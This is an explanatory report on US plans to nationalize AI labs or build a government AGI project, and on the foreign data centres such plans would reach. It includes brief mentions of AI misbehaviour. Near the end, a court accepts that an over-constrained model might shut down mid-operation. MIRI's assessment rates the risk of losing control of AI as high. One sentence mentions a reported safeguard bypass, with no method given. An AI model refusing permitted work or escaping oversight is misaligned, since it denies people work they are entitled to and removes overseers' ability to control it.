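# US plans to nationalize AI labs or build a government AGI project, and the AI data centers in partner countries

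## What would be taken over, and where the computers are

Proposals for the US government to take charge of advanced AI range from a public stake in OpenAI to a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Most rest on the assumption that the computers are in the United States, as most are. But OpenAI and its partners have also announced large sites abroad, including Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi and Stargate Norway near Narvik. (Stargate is OpenAI's name for its biggest data center projects.) If the US government took over OpenAI, it would probably hold some contracts at these sites, plus copies of OpenAI's models if any are running there. It would not hold the chips unless it also took over their owners or made a deal with them.

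In a government AGI project, the US government leads a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and pools labs, staff and computers. People use "nationalization" loosely, but here it means that the state takes ownership of a company, through its shares or its assets. Under soft nationalization, the company stays in private hands and the state directs it through contracts, orders, licensing or security rules. The proposals of 2026 cover public stakes, government direction and outright ownership, and a government AGI project could in principle use any of these.

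### The layers of a data center

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that work together as one machine, called a cluster. It has at least seven layers, and each can have a different owner. Suppose an American lab has signed a five-year contract for all the computing power, or compute, at Northport, an invented site in a country on good terms with the United States. The lab is the site's off-taker, meaning it has committed to buy the capacity but doesn't own the site. The US government then buys every share in the lab.

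| Layer | Who holds it at Northport | After the US buys the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The host country's port authority | No change |
| Building | A local developer, on a long lease | No change |
| Power supply | The host country's state utility | No change |
| Chips | A cloud company from a third country, which borrowed against them | No change |
| Operator | The same cloud company | No change |
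| Customer | The lab | The US government controls the customer |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | The lab owns them; a copy sits on the cloud company's machines | The US government controls the owner; the copy stays where it is |

Washington could now decide which jobs run at Northport, and it would have to pay the bill. It could not ship the chips to Virginia. If it stopped paying, the cloud company could look for another tenant. The government would own the model through the lab, but anyone at the site with a usable copy of the weights could run it.

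Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Some clusters also have less visible owners, such as a developer or outside investors in a joint venture, and some are collateral for loans. By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from its competitor xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

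That newsletter also indicates how much compute a government would gain the use of by taking over OpenAI alone. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (the H100-equivalent is the standard unit for comparing clusters with different hardware). This was 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold by then were running. Other companies own the chips OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI compute at that date. A government that wanted the machines themselves would have to take them from the cloud companies.

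Inside the United States this is more a nuisance than an obstacle, because Microsoft and Oracle are as subject to American law as OpenAI is. At Northport, the landlord, the utility and the cloud company all answer to other governments. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place. It records nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies and one located in Switzerland, compared with one held by Vietnamese companies and four located in Vietnam. It stresses that neither kind of connection by itself amounts to government control.

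### How much of it is abroad

Policy papers usually quote figures from Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses it to put about 75 percent of the world's advanced cluster capacity in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent in China, which leaves 11 percent for all other countries. No American project could expect to use China's clusters, and if they are excluded, the share outside the United States is 11 ÷ 86, or about 13 percent. (Epoch AI itself gives China 15 percent, which lowers the result to 12 percent.) That share is spread across many countries, and the entire European Union had less than 5 percent of the world total.

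These numbers describe May 2025, and the stock of AI compute tripled over that year. They also cover only known clusters. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same database, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because so little about Chinese sites is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. Much of the capacity can be rented over the internet, so a lab in San Francisco can train a model on a cluster in Finland.

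Newer figures are based on customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go after packaging because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent is a fifth of the non-Chinese total. The increase from 11 to 18 percent is not evidence of growth abroad, because customs data also include chips in sites too small or too discreet for a list of known clusters. If anything, the share outside the United States is falling. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. That leaves 22 percent for all other countries, China included, compared with 28 percent over the whole period.

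Customs data can also miss smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the computing capacity attributed to Malaysia may therefore be in China. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, so even if the shares based on customs data miss all of it, the portion outside the US and China would still be around 15 percent.

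A range of 10 to 20 percent of the non-Chinese total is about as precise as the evidence allows. There is no figure for how much of the capacity abroad belongs to American companies, which would matter more for a takeover. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include where the chips are, and its location data do not cover all the owners.

### Why companies build abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put data centers. It compares a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center across ten countries over a twelve-year life. A site of that size is large but no longer big enough to train the most advanced models. The inputs are construction and chip costs, electricity, staff, taxes, expected revenue and the time from project approval to running chips. This last input, "time to power", mattered more than any other cost or policy they tested.

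In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. Delay is expensive because a site brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and money that arrives later is worth less. The individual figures are rough. Oddly, the second six months of delay cost $190 million in the model and the third six months cost $334 million, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of factors than on any single number.

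Their estimates of time to power range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24, the United Kingdom at 34 and South Korea at 40. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. In most other countries, developers join a queue for a grid connection. Some avoid the queue by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines. Without that option, American timelines would be closer to Germany's. On these assumptions, the UAE is the most valuable of the ten locations, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States.

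That margin is thin, since a 5 percent rise in revenue would add 8.5 percent to a site's value. Customers therefore matter more than location. The estimates also predate the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States, or 7.8 percent behind if the war is long.

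American companies also build data centers in Britain, so speed is only part of the explanation. Many countries have privacy and data sovereignty laws that require some work to run on local machines. Some services, such as live translation or control of industrial robots, may also need a data center nearby because signals take time to travel. Data centers built for these reasons serve people in the host country. If the US government redirected them to train its own model, local hospitals, banks and ministries would lose computing power they had come to rely on.

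Gulf governments offer capital as well as energy, which directly affects who owns the data centers. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's upfront cost, so an investor who pays for a site is paying mostly for equipment that a takeover of the lab would not include. Other countries also have capital to invest, and Norway's sovereign fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, but Gulf governments have been unusually keen to spend theirs on AI. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt this investment.

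The newest reason for American developers to look abroad is political. They have kept up their pace by building in friendly states, especially Texas, but the elections of November 3, 2026 left them fewer such states to choose from. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that data centers figured in 41 ballot measures across ten states. Democrats also gained governorships in states with 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Texas is one of those states. Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost there, had been enthusiastic about data centers before he began a temporary moratorium on building them, according to WIRED.

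Data Center Watch (2026) reviewed the midterm winners' public positions in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*. It found that about 35 percent of the elected governors supported some kind of data center ban or moratorium, compared with only 16 percent of the elected members of Congress. A national ban therefore looks unlikely, though a patchwork of state and local bans looks likely. Analysts told CBS News that they expect construction to slow (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026). Within days of the vote, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centers (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

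Whether projects will move overseas as a result is still a guess, but the Carnegie model shows why they might. If American timelines lengthen by a year, the United States falls from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Two other findings weigh against a move. First, the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026. While that lasts, a cluster in Narvik uses chips that could have gone to Ohio, so the choice of site affects who can take control of the world's compute more than how much of it there is. Second, Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank study of 85 countries, calculates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent between them, so even modest worries about regulation, financing or political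 alignment can cancel the gain from cheap power. Lokshin was considering buyers' doubts about host countries, but a host country's doubts about an American tenant that had just become an arm of the US government could presumably have a similar effect.

### Allies and other partners

Norway, the United Kingdom, Finland, Canada, France and Germany are treaty allies of the United States through NATO, and Australia and South Korea are allies through separate defense treaties. The UAE and India cooperate with the United States without such a treaty. Seven of the nine foreign countries in the Carnegie model are treaty allies, but the one where building is fastest is not.

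Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this should worry American officials. They cite the Gulf governments' close ties to China, their interest in AI for surveillance and the danger of war. They would rather Washington spread the buildout across a coalition of democracies. They also doubt that the Gulf could power it, since the Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

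The distinction is less reassuring in a takeover, because a defense treaty is a promise about armed attack and does not oblige Norway to accept the US government as the new controlling customer of a data center. An objection from Norway or the UK would go through regulators, courts and parliaments, which are slow but hard to pressure. In Abu Dhabi, the officials who can tell a utility to connect an AI site first could also have it disconnect one.

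## The Manhattan-style plans and their assumption of American clusters

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. Later writers on an "AI Manhattan Project" mostly start from his version, even when they disagree with it.

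Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made commitments to the White House in 2023. He doesn't expect Washington to buy them outright, though he doesn't rule it out. The government would instead deal with them roughly as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of the labs, the big cloud companies and the state. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. Most of this would count as soft nationalization.

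Since the labs rent most of their compute, the cloud companies matter most in that joint venture. They would bring the chips, including any they own abroad.

### Why Aschenbrenner wants the clusters at home

Aschenbrenner wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the usual AI chips) and to make sure the new clusters are built in the United States. He gives his reasons in an earlier chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. At the time, there were rumors of a cluster in Kuwait with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, and Gulf governments were offering American companies land and power on a scale that was hard to find in the United States.

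Aschenbrenner sees three dangers in accepting offers to host AGI data centers abroad. The hosts could steal the weights, since physical access makes it much easier to pick up the signals that computers leak. They could seize the data center late in the race and use it to build AGI themselves. Or they could use the threat of doing either to pressure Washington, as oil producers did with oil in the 1970s. He compares relying on foreign chip factories to relying on foreign uranium deposits, and putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear bombs there. He would therefore put new chip factories in Japan and South Korea, which build them well, and keep the data centers in the United States.

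The obvious objection is that the United States may not have enough electricity for these clusters. By his rough forecast, the largest training cluster would need 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 around 2028 and 100 around 2030, and the last figure is more than a fifth of what American power stations produce. He replies that the country has enough natural gas to supply the power. About 1,200 new wells in the shale fields around Pennsylvania would fuel a 100-gigawatt cluster, and 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion. In his view, the only obstacles are permits, utility regulation and climate commitments.

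The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about the same constraint, warning that if trends in American power supply continued, most new AI data centers, and possibly most training, would have to go abroad. So far Aschenbrenner has been more accurate, since the American share of new AI compute has, if anything, been rising. Prospective state-level bans could still prove IFP right.

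Aschenbrenner also wants a coalition of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other close allies would contribute their industry. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would give up any superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they use AI.

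The coalition and the American clusters are compatible on paper, because he asks each partner for something other than a data center. Chips already abroad could stay there while new ones go to Pennsylvania or Texas. He isn't entirely consistent about where the clusters should be. In the chapter on clusters he would accept sites in "close democratic allies", but in the chapter on the project he mentions only the United States.

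Aschenbrenner hopes that the coalition will check how the United States uses superintelligence, but that check weakens as Washington keeps more of the clusters at home. A partner with no cluster has only the treaty to rely on. If Washington ignored the treaty, the partner could not run the model itself or switch off any of the computers running it. South Korea could at least slow the supply of memory chips, though that would affect next year's cluster more than this year's. Norway has power and land to offer, so it would have very little to withhold if nobody built there.

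The offer to the wider group has a similar gap. A country with no AI industry gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence. The UAE hosts a large American-designed cluster, so it would give up more, and Washington would have more trouble checking that it kept the promise.

### Legal powers that stop at the border

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission only advises Congress, but this was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

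The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. The recommendation doesn't specify where the computers should be.

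The project could contract for capacity almost anywhere if the seller agreed, but a DX rating has a shorter reach. The rating rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets federal agencies require "companies in the U.S." to put certain orders first, according to *Defense Production Act* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office. A DX order could put the project ahead of every other buyer of Nvidia chips, but it could not oblige a Norwegian developer to hand over a building or an Emirati utility to supply power. The main effect of a DX rating abroad would therefore be to stop new chips from arriving. That might be useful against a rival, but it would make little sense to do this to a partner state whose sites Washington hoped to use.

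The same law has a more drastic role in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but considers how to make such a project less dangerous. Her recommendations include a board of technical experts with legal power to block training runs, emergency procedures for halting work, and a division that tracks foreign AI projects.

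According to a footnote, the government might centralize development without buying any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control how the market distributes essential materials, services and facilities. If the project took all the compute that frontier training runs require, nobody else could do one, even though no law prohibited it and shareholders still owned the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the government could use the act this way, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

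Even if the US government could monopolize large-scale AI training at home, a large amount of compute would remain abroad. The compute outside the United States and China came to roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least as much as OpenAI was using. These chips are spread over many countries and owners, so no lab could simply move its work there, and the US government might be able to give orders to the American owners. But a de facto ban on private training in the United States would make this compute much more valuable, because any lab, investor or government that wanted to train a large model without the US government would have to use it. To prevent this, the United States would need either export controls on new chips, which would not affect those already delivered, or agreements with the host states.

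### One secure campus

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed work on where to put such a project. The founders of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people for it, including lab researchers, data center executives and former special forces operators. They want superintelligence "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". In practice, they envision new data centers in the middle of the country, far from any city, with security-cleared staff.

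Harris and Harris assume that China would try to steal the project's weights and, failing that, to wreck its machines. Their security experts thought protection against the best state hackers would require new buildings. Some defenses affect the layout of the site, such as the distance between the servers and the outer walls, and several teams that studied whether existing data centers could be upgraded had tentatively concluded that they couldn't. Although spreading the cluster over several campuses would make it harder to spot and easier to power, intelligence specialists advised against it because they considered the links between campuses too vulnerable, even on private fiber-optic lines.

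These standards exclude Narvik, Abu Dhabi and nearly every site in Texas. If Harris and Harris are right, a government that took over OpenAI and its suppliers would acquire no site, at home or abroad, fit for its most sensitive training runs. The existing clusters could still run ordinary models and less sensitive experiments. Harris and Harris add that if Washington recognizes the need too late to build new sites, it will have to retrofit key facilities as best it can. This seems more likely, since secure construction takes years and their interviewees expected very powerful AI soon.

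Building a campus in Kansas would remove the foreign landlord but not the foreign suppliers, and a spy or saboteur could work through either. Harris and Harris calculate that an Arizona factory owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could produce about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. But most of those chips would have had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small controllers that manage servers, and most American transformer substations contain Chinese parts. Harris and Harris expect it to take years to move these supply chains to the United States or its allies.

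Much of this is hard to check because the interviewees are mostly anonymous and Harris and Harris have blacked out many passages. Citing unnamed former officials, they say that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. The engineering points about construction times and layout are more solid than the claims about spies and are enough to support the argument for new sites.

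Harris and Harris treat partner states as beneficiaries of the plan, which would commit the United States to sharing the gains from superintelligence with its allies, partly to keep them on its side. Overseas clusters come up mainly in an anonymous researcher's complaint that the head of one lab would be willing to build them under totalitarian governments.

### How large the project could be

The Epoch AI newsletter *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large such a project could be. It defines the project as one that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's AI resources, and whose spending on compute reaches the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks.

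The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, about $122 billion a year at today's size of the economy. At the height of Apollo, NASA received 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. (Aschenbrenner puts both programs at 0.4 percent.) Berg and Ho use the higher figure and suppose that the government spends it every year for three years. They assume that 80 percent goes on hardware, that chips get 30 percent better value each year and that the chips do 40 percent of the work they could do in theory. If all of them then trained one model for 100 days, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. (The unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic.)

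As a check, Berg and Ho also project Nvidia's sales forward, keep only the American share and assume that one project gets all of it. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. A run of that size would use about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model in mid-2025, and it would come about two years ahead of the normal trend.

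Running 27 million H100-equivalents would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The figure would be far higher if newer chips didn't need less power for the same work. Berg and Ho deliberately take the hardest case, in which all the chips are in one place, and still don't think power would stop the project. American developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim turbines and electricity from nearby plants.

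The first method counts dollars, which could buy chips for a site in any country, while the second counts only chips in the United States. Berg and Ho don't calculate what the rest of the world would add, but the shares of world compute from the last section allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that every country except China contributes all its chips, and that training compute normally grows fourfold a year.

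| Capacity counted | H100-equivalents | Training run | Gain over US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 27 million | 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP | None |
| With other countries, by the list of known clusters | 31 million | 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 weeks of normal growth |
| With other countries, by customs records | 34 million | 3.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 8 weeks of normal growth |

If the aim is one giant training run, the planners lose little by leaving foreign clusters out. Even a loss of five to eight weeks is a high estimate, because chips in Finland can't join a run in Pennsylvania unless training works well across distant sites. Aschenbrenner calls this a key uncertainty, and the experts whom Harris and Harris interviewed would object to the links between sites. Foreign sites would be more useful for running existing models, since serving customers from Narvik frees some capacity in Ohio.

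Based on its share in the customs records, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, already more than half of the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. The two counts are not quite comparable, since the newer one includes Google's own chips and theirs doesn't. Still, world compute tripled in 2025. If the American stock only doubled in 2026, it would pass 27 million a year early without any government project.

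The spending test is also out of date. In early 2025, before Berg and Ho wrote, analysts already expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, most of it for AI. Private spending had reached Apollo's share of the economy without a government project.

A government could still consolidate American compute. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling it would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, which is worth about a year of progress. Newer figures suggest a slightly larger gain, since a single American project would have had five to seven times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

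Chips alone would not guarantee that year. Berg and Ho point out that a much larger model first needs a series of test runs, which take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start such a project, would also cut off most of its hardware.

### Whether a project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable and says he is forecasting it more than recommending it. Some critics accept his premises but reject his conclusion. They argue that even if AI becomes enormously powerful and every army comes to depend on it, governments could remain customers, as they mostly did for electricity, steel and computers. Stealth bombers, for example, come out of a largely open industrial base, and the state guards only the last few steps. These critics see nuclear weapons as an exception and a poor guide to a technology with thousands of civilian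 uses.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and warn against treating it as a "wonder weapon". Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to a government role. They object to the secrecy and concentration of power in a Manhattan-style project. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They think a secret military AGI program would make the public distrust AI in the same way.

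Chessen and Martell also fear that a Manhattan-style project would set off a race that favors China. Training compute depends on large construction projects, and China adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. They would instead follow the model of Apollo, with a public program under civilian leadership that pays for energy, safety research, education and help for small businesses that want to use AI.

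The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, gives a harsher assessment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures, including a "US National Project". They rate its risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but they rate the risks of war, permanent authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high. These ratings are judgments, and readers who think AI will be easy to control will discount the last one. One of the unanswered questions Barnett and Scher list is how the project would bring in AI projects in other countries.

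Aschenbrenner's best reply to the comparison with electricity is about theft. Someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build a factory, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. This is a good reason for the intelligence agencies to protect the labs, but a weaker reason to merge them, since the government could impose strict security on three companies as well as on one. To justify the merger, he relies more on the argument that no democracy would let a company's chief executive command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

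Harris and Harris respond to the charge that a project would start a race by arguing that the race has already begun. They point to a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI, announced within days of OpenAI's Stargate. They also don't think the United States could hide a project, because it would use too much electricity. They would rather publicize it and put it under democratic oversight, because they expect that other countries will have to choose sides and will prefer the more accountable one. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. He admits that the government may run it badly.

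Oversight by Congress might reassure Americans, who elect it, but it would do less to reassure a host state. If the project used a cluster in Norway, the Norwegian government would be hosting a foreign security agency whose work it could not inspect, and its voters might trust that arrangement even less than Americans trusted nuclear power. Chessen and Martell don't discuss sites abroad, but their warning about secrecy probably applies even more strongly there.

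Aschenbrenner's forecast of an "inevitable" government project is also weaker than it sounds. He would count a set of defense contracts like Boeing's as a government project, so long as the national security state was in effect directing the work. The forecast is therefore much easier to believe than a forecast of nationalization, and it could come true without giving Washington control of any chips abroad.

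## The 2026 proposals for public stakes, government direction and ownership

Aschenbrenner predicted that defense contracts would draw the labs into a government project, but he said little about who would own them. In 2026 the American debate turned to ownership. OpenAI's chief executive, the president, a senator and several writers suggested that the public should own between 5 and 100 percent of the leading labs. The Pentagon tried to direct one lab without owning any of it. By early December 2026, none of the ownership plans had become a law or a signed deal.

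### The 5 percent offer

The mildest proposal came from OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised a government stake with Trump in early 2025, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS summarized in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). The idea was that companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns would pay for public purposes, such as a dividend to every household. By July 2026 Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At the trillion-dollar valuation investors were discussing that summer, OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $50 billion.

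Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Trump liked the idea but never committed to it. In June he told reporters that the public could become a partner in the AI companies. In an interview published on October 1 he ruled out nationalizing the labs, but said "I might" when asked about taking shares (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His model was the chipmaker Intel, where he said the government had made about $60 billion on its 10 percent stake. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts about 20 private companies in which his administration already holds some kind of stake.

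OpenAI's documents project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, suspects that a public stake would be a disguised bailout. The July offer isn't quite a bailout, since donated shares bring the company no cash. A stake would be closer to one if the government later felt obliged to rescue a company it partly owned.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

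Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to agree, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if he didn't.

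Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in Title I of the act. The first is the power to put government orders ahead of others, which agencies use regularly and nobody disputed in Anthropic's case. The dispute was over the second, the allocation power, and whether it lets the president impose contracts and allocate services on any conditions he chooses. The government has barely used this power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

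The strength of Hegseth's legal case depended on what he wanted. If he wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, he could argue that this was an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favors the government. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, his case was weaker, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat how a company trains its model as expression.

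Democratic senators objected at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren accused Trump and Hegseth of trying to use the act for extortion. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the Friday deadline. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had already noted how hard it was to reconcile treating Claude as essential to national defense with treating its maker as a danger to it.

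Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one version as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Lin blocked both orders. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

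Of these measures, the order to contractors could have had the greatest effect abroad. Amazon and Google are military contractors and also Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. If they had followed the order as written, Anthropic would have lost access to their machines in every country. Foreign governments would have had no say, because the order worked entirely through American companies.

The government has also found gentler ways to direct the labs. A June 2 executive order asks them to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. Soon afterward, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that episode as the first real test of an emerging system and expects control to grow in stages. Reporting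 duties would come first, then required permission for training runs and releases, then classified work and government-directed compute. Outright nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. So far, events look more like this gradual expansion than a sudden Manhattan Project.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers will end on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts again. The act was due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap spending law extended it, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The powers have lapsed before, most recently for several weeks in late 2025.

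A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee voted 41 to 0 for the bill and that the Senate had no matching bill as of August. The restriction might not protect a lab for long, because the president declares national emergencies.

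### From half the shares to outright ownership

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, collect dividends and have seats on the companies' boards. If a company paid with newly issued shares, it would have to issue one for every existing share to give the fund half. Current owners would keep their shares, but their combined stake would fall to 50 percent of the company.

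Besides the money, Sanders wants the government to have votes, which he argues it could use to block decisions that would harm Americans and push for ones that would help them. Half the votes would give Washington far more control than the 5 percent offer, though it would still be one vote short of a majority. The bill has not passed and will expire when the current Congress ends in January, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

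In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. They think the companies may never turn a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, with oversight by Congress, and the computing side would become a regulated utility under local or regional ownership, like a water company.

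The two labs rent nearly all of their compute, so the utility would start out with leases and very few machines. The cloud companies that own the machines are not failing. A lease on compute in Narvik, Norway, would also be hard to fit into a local utility in Ohio.

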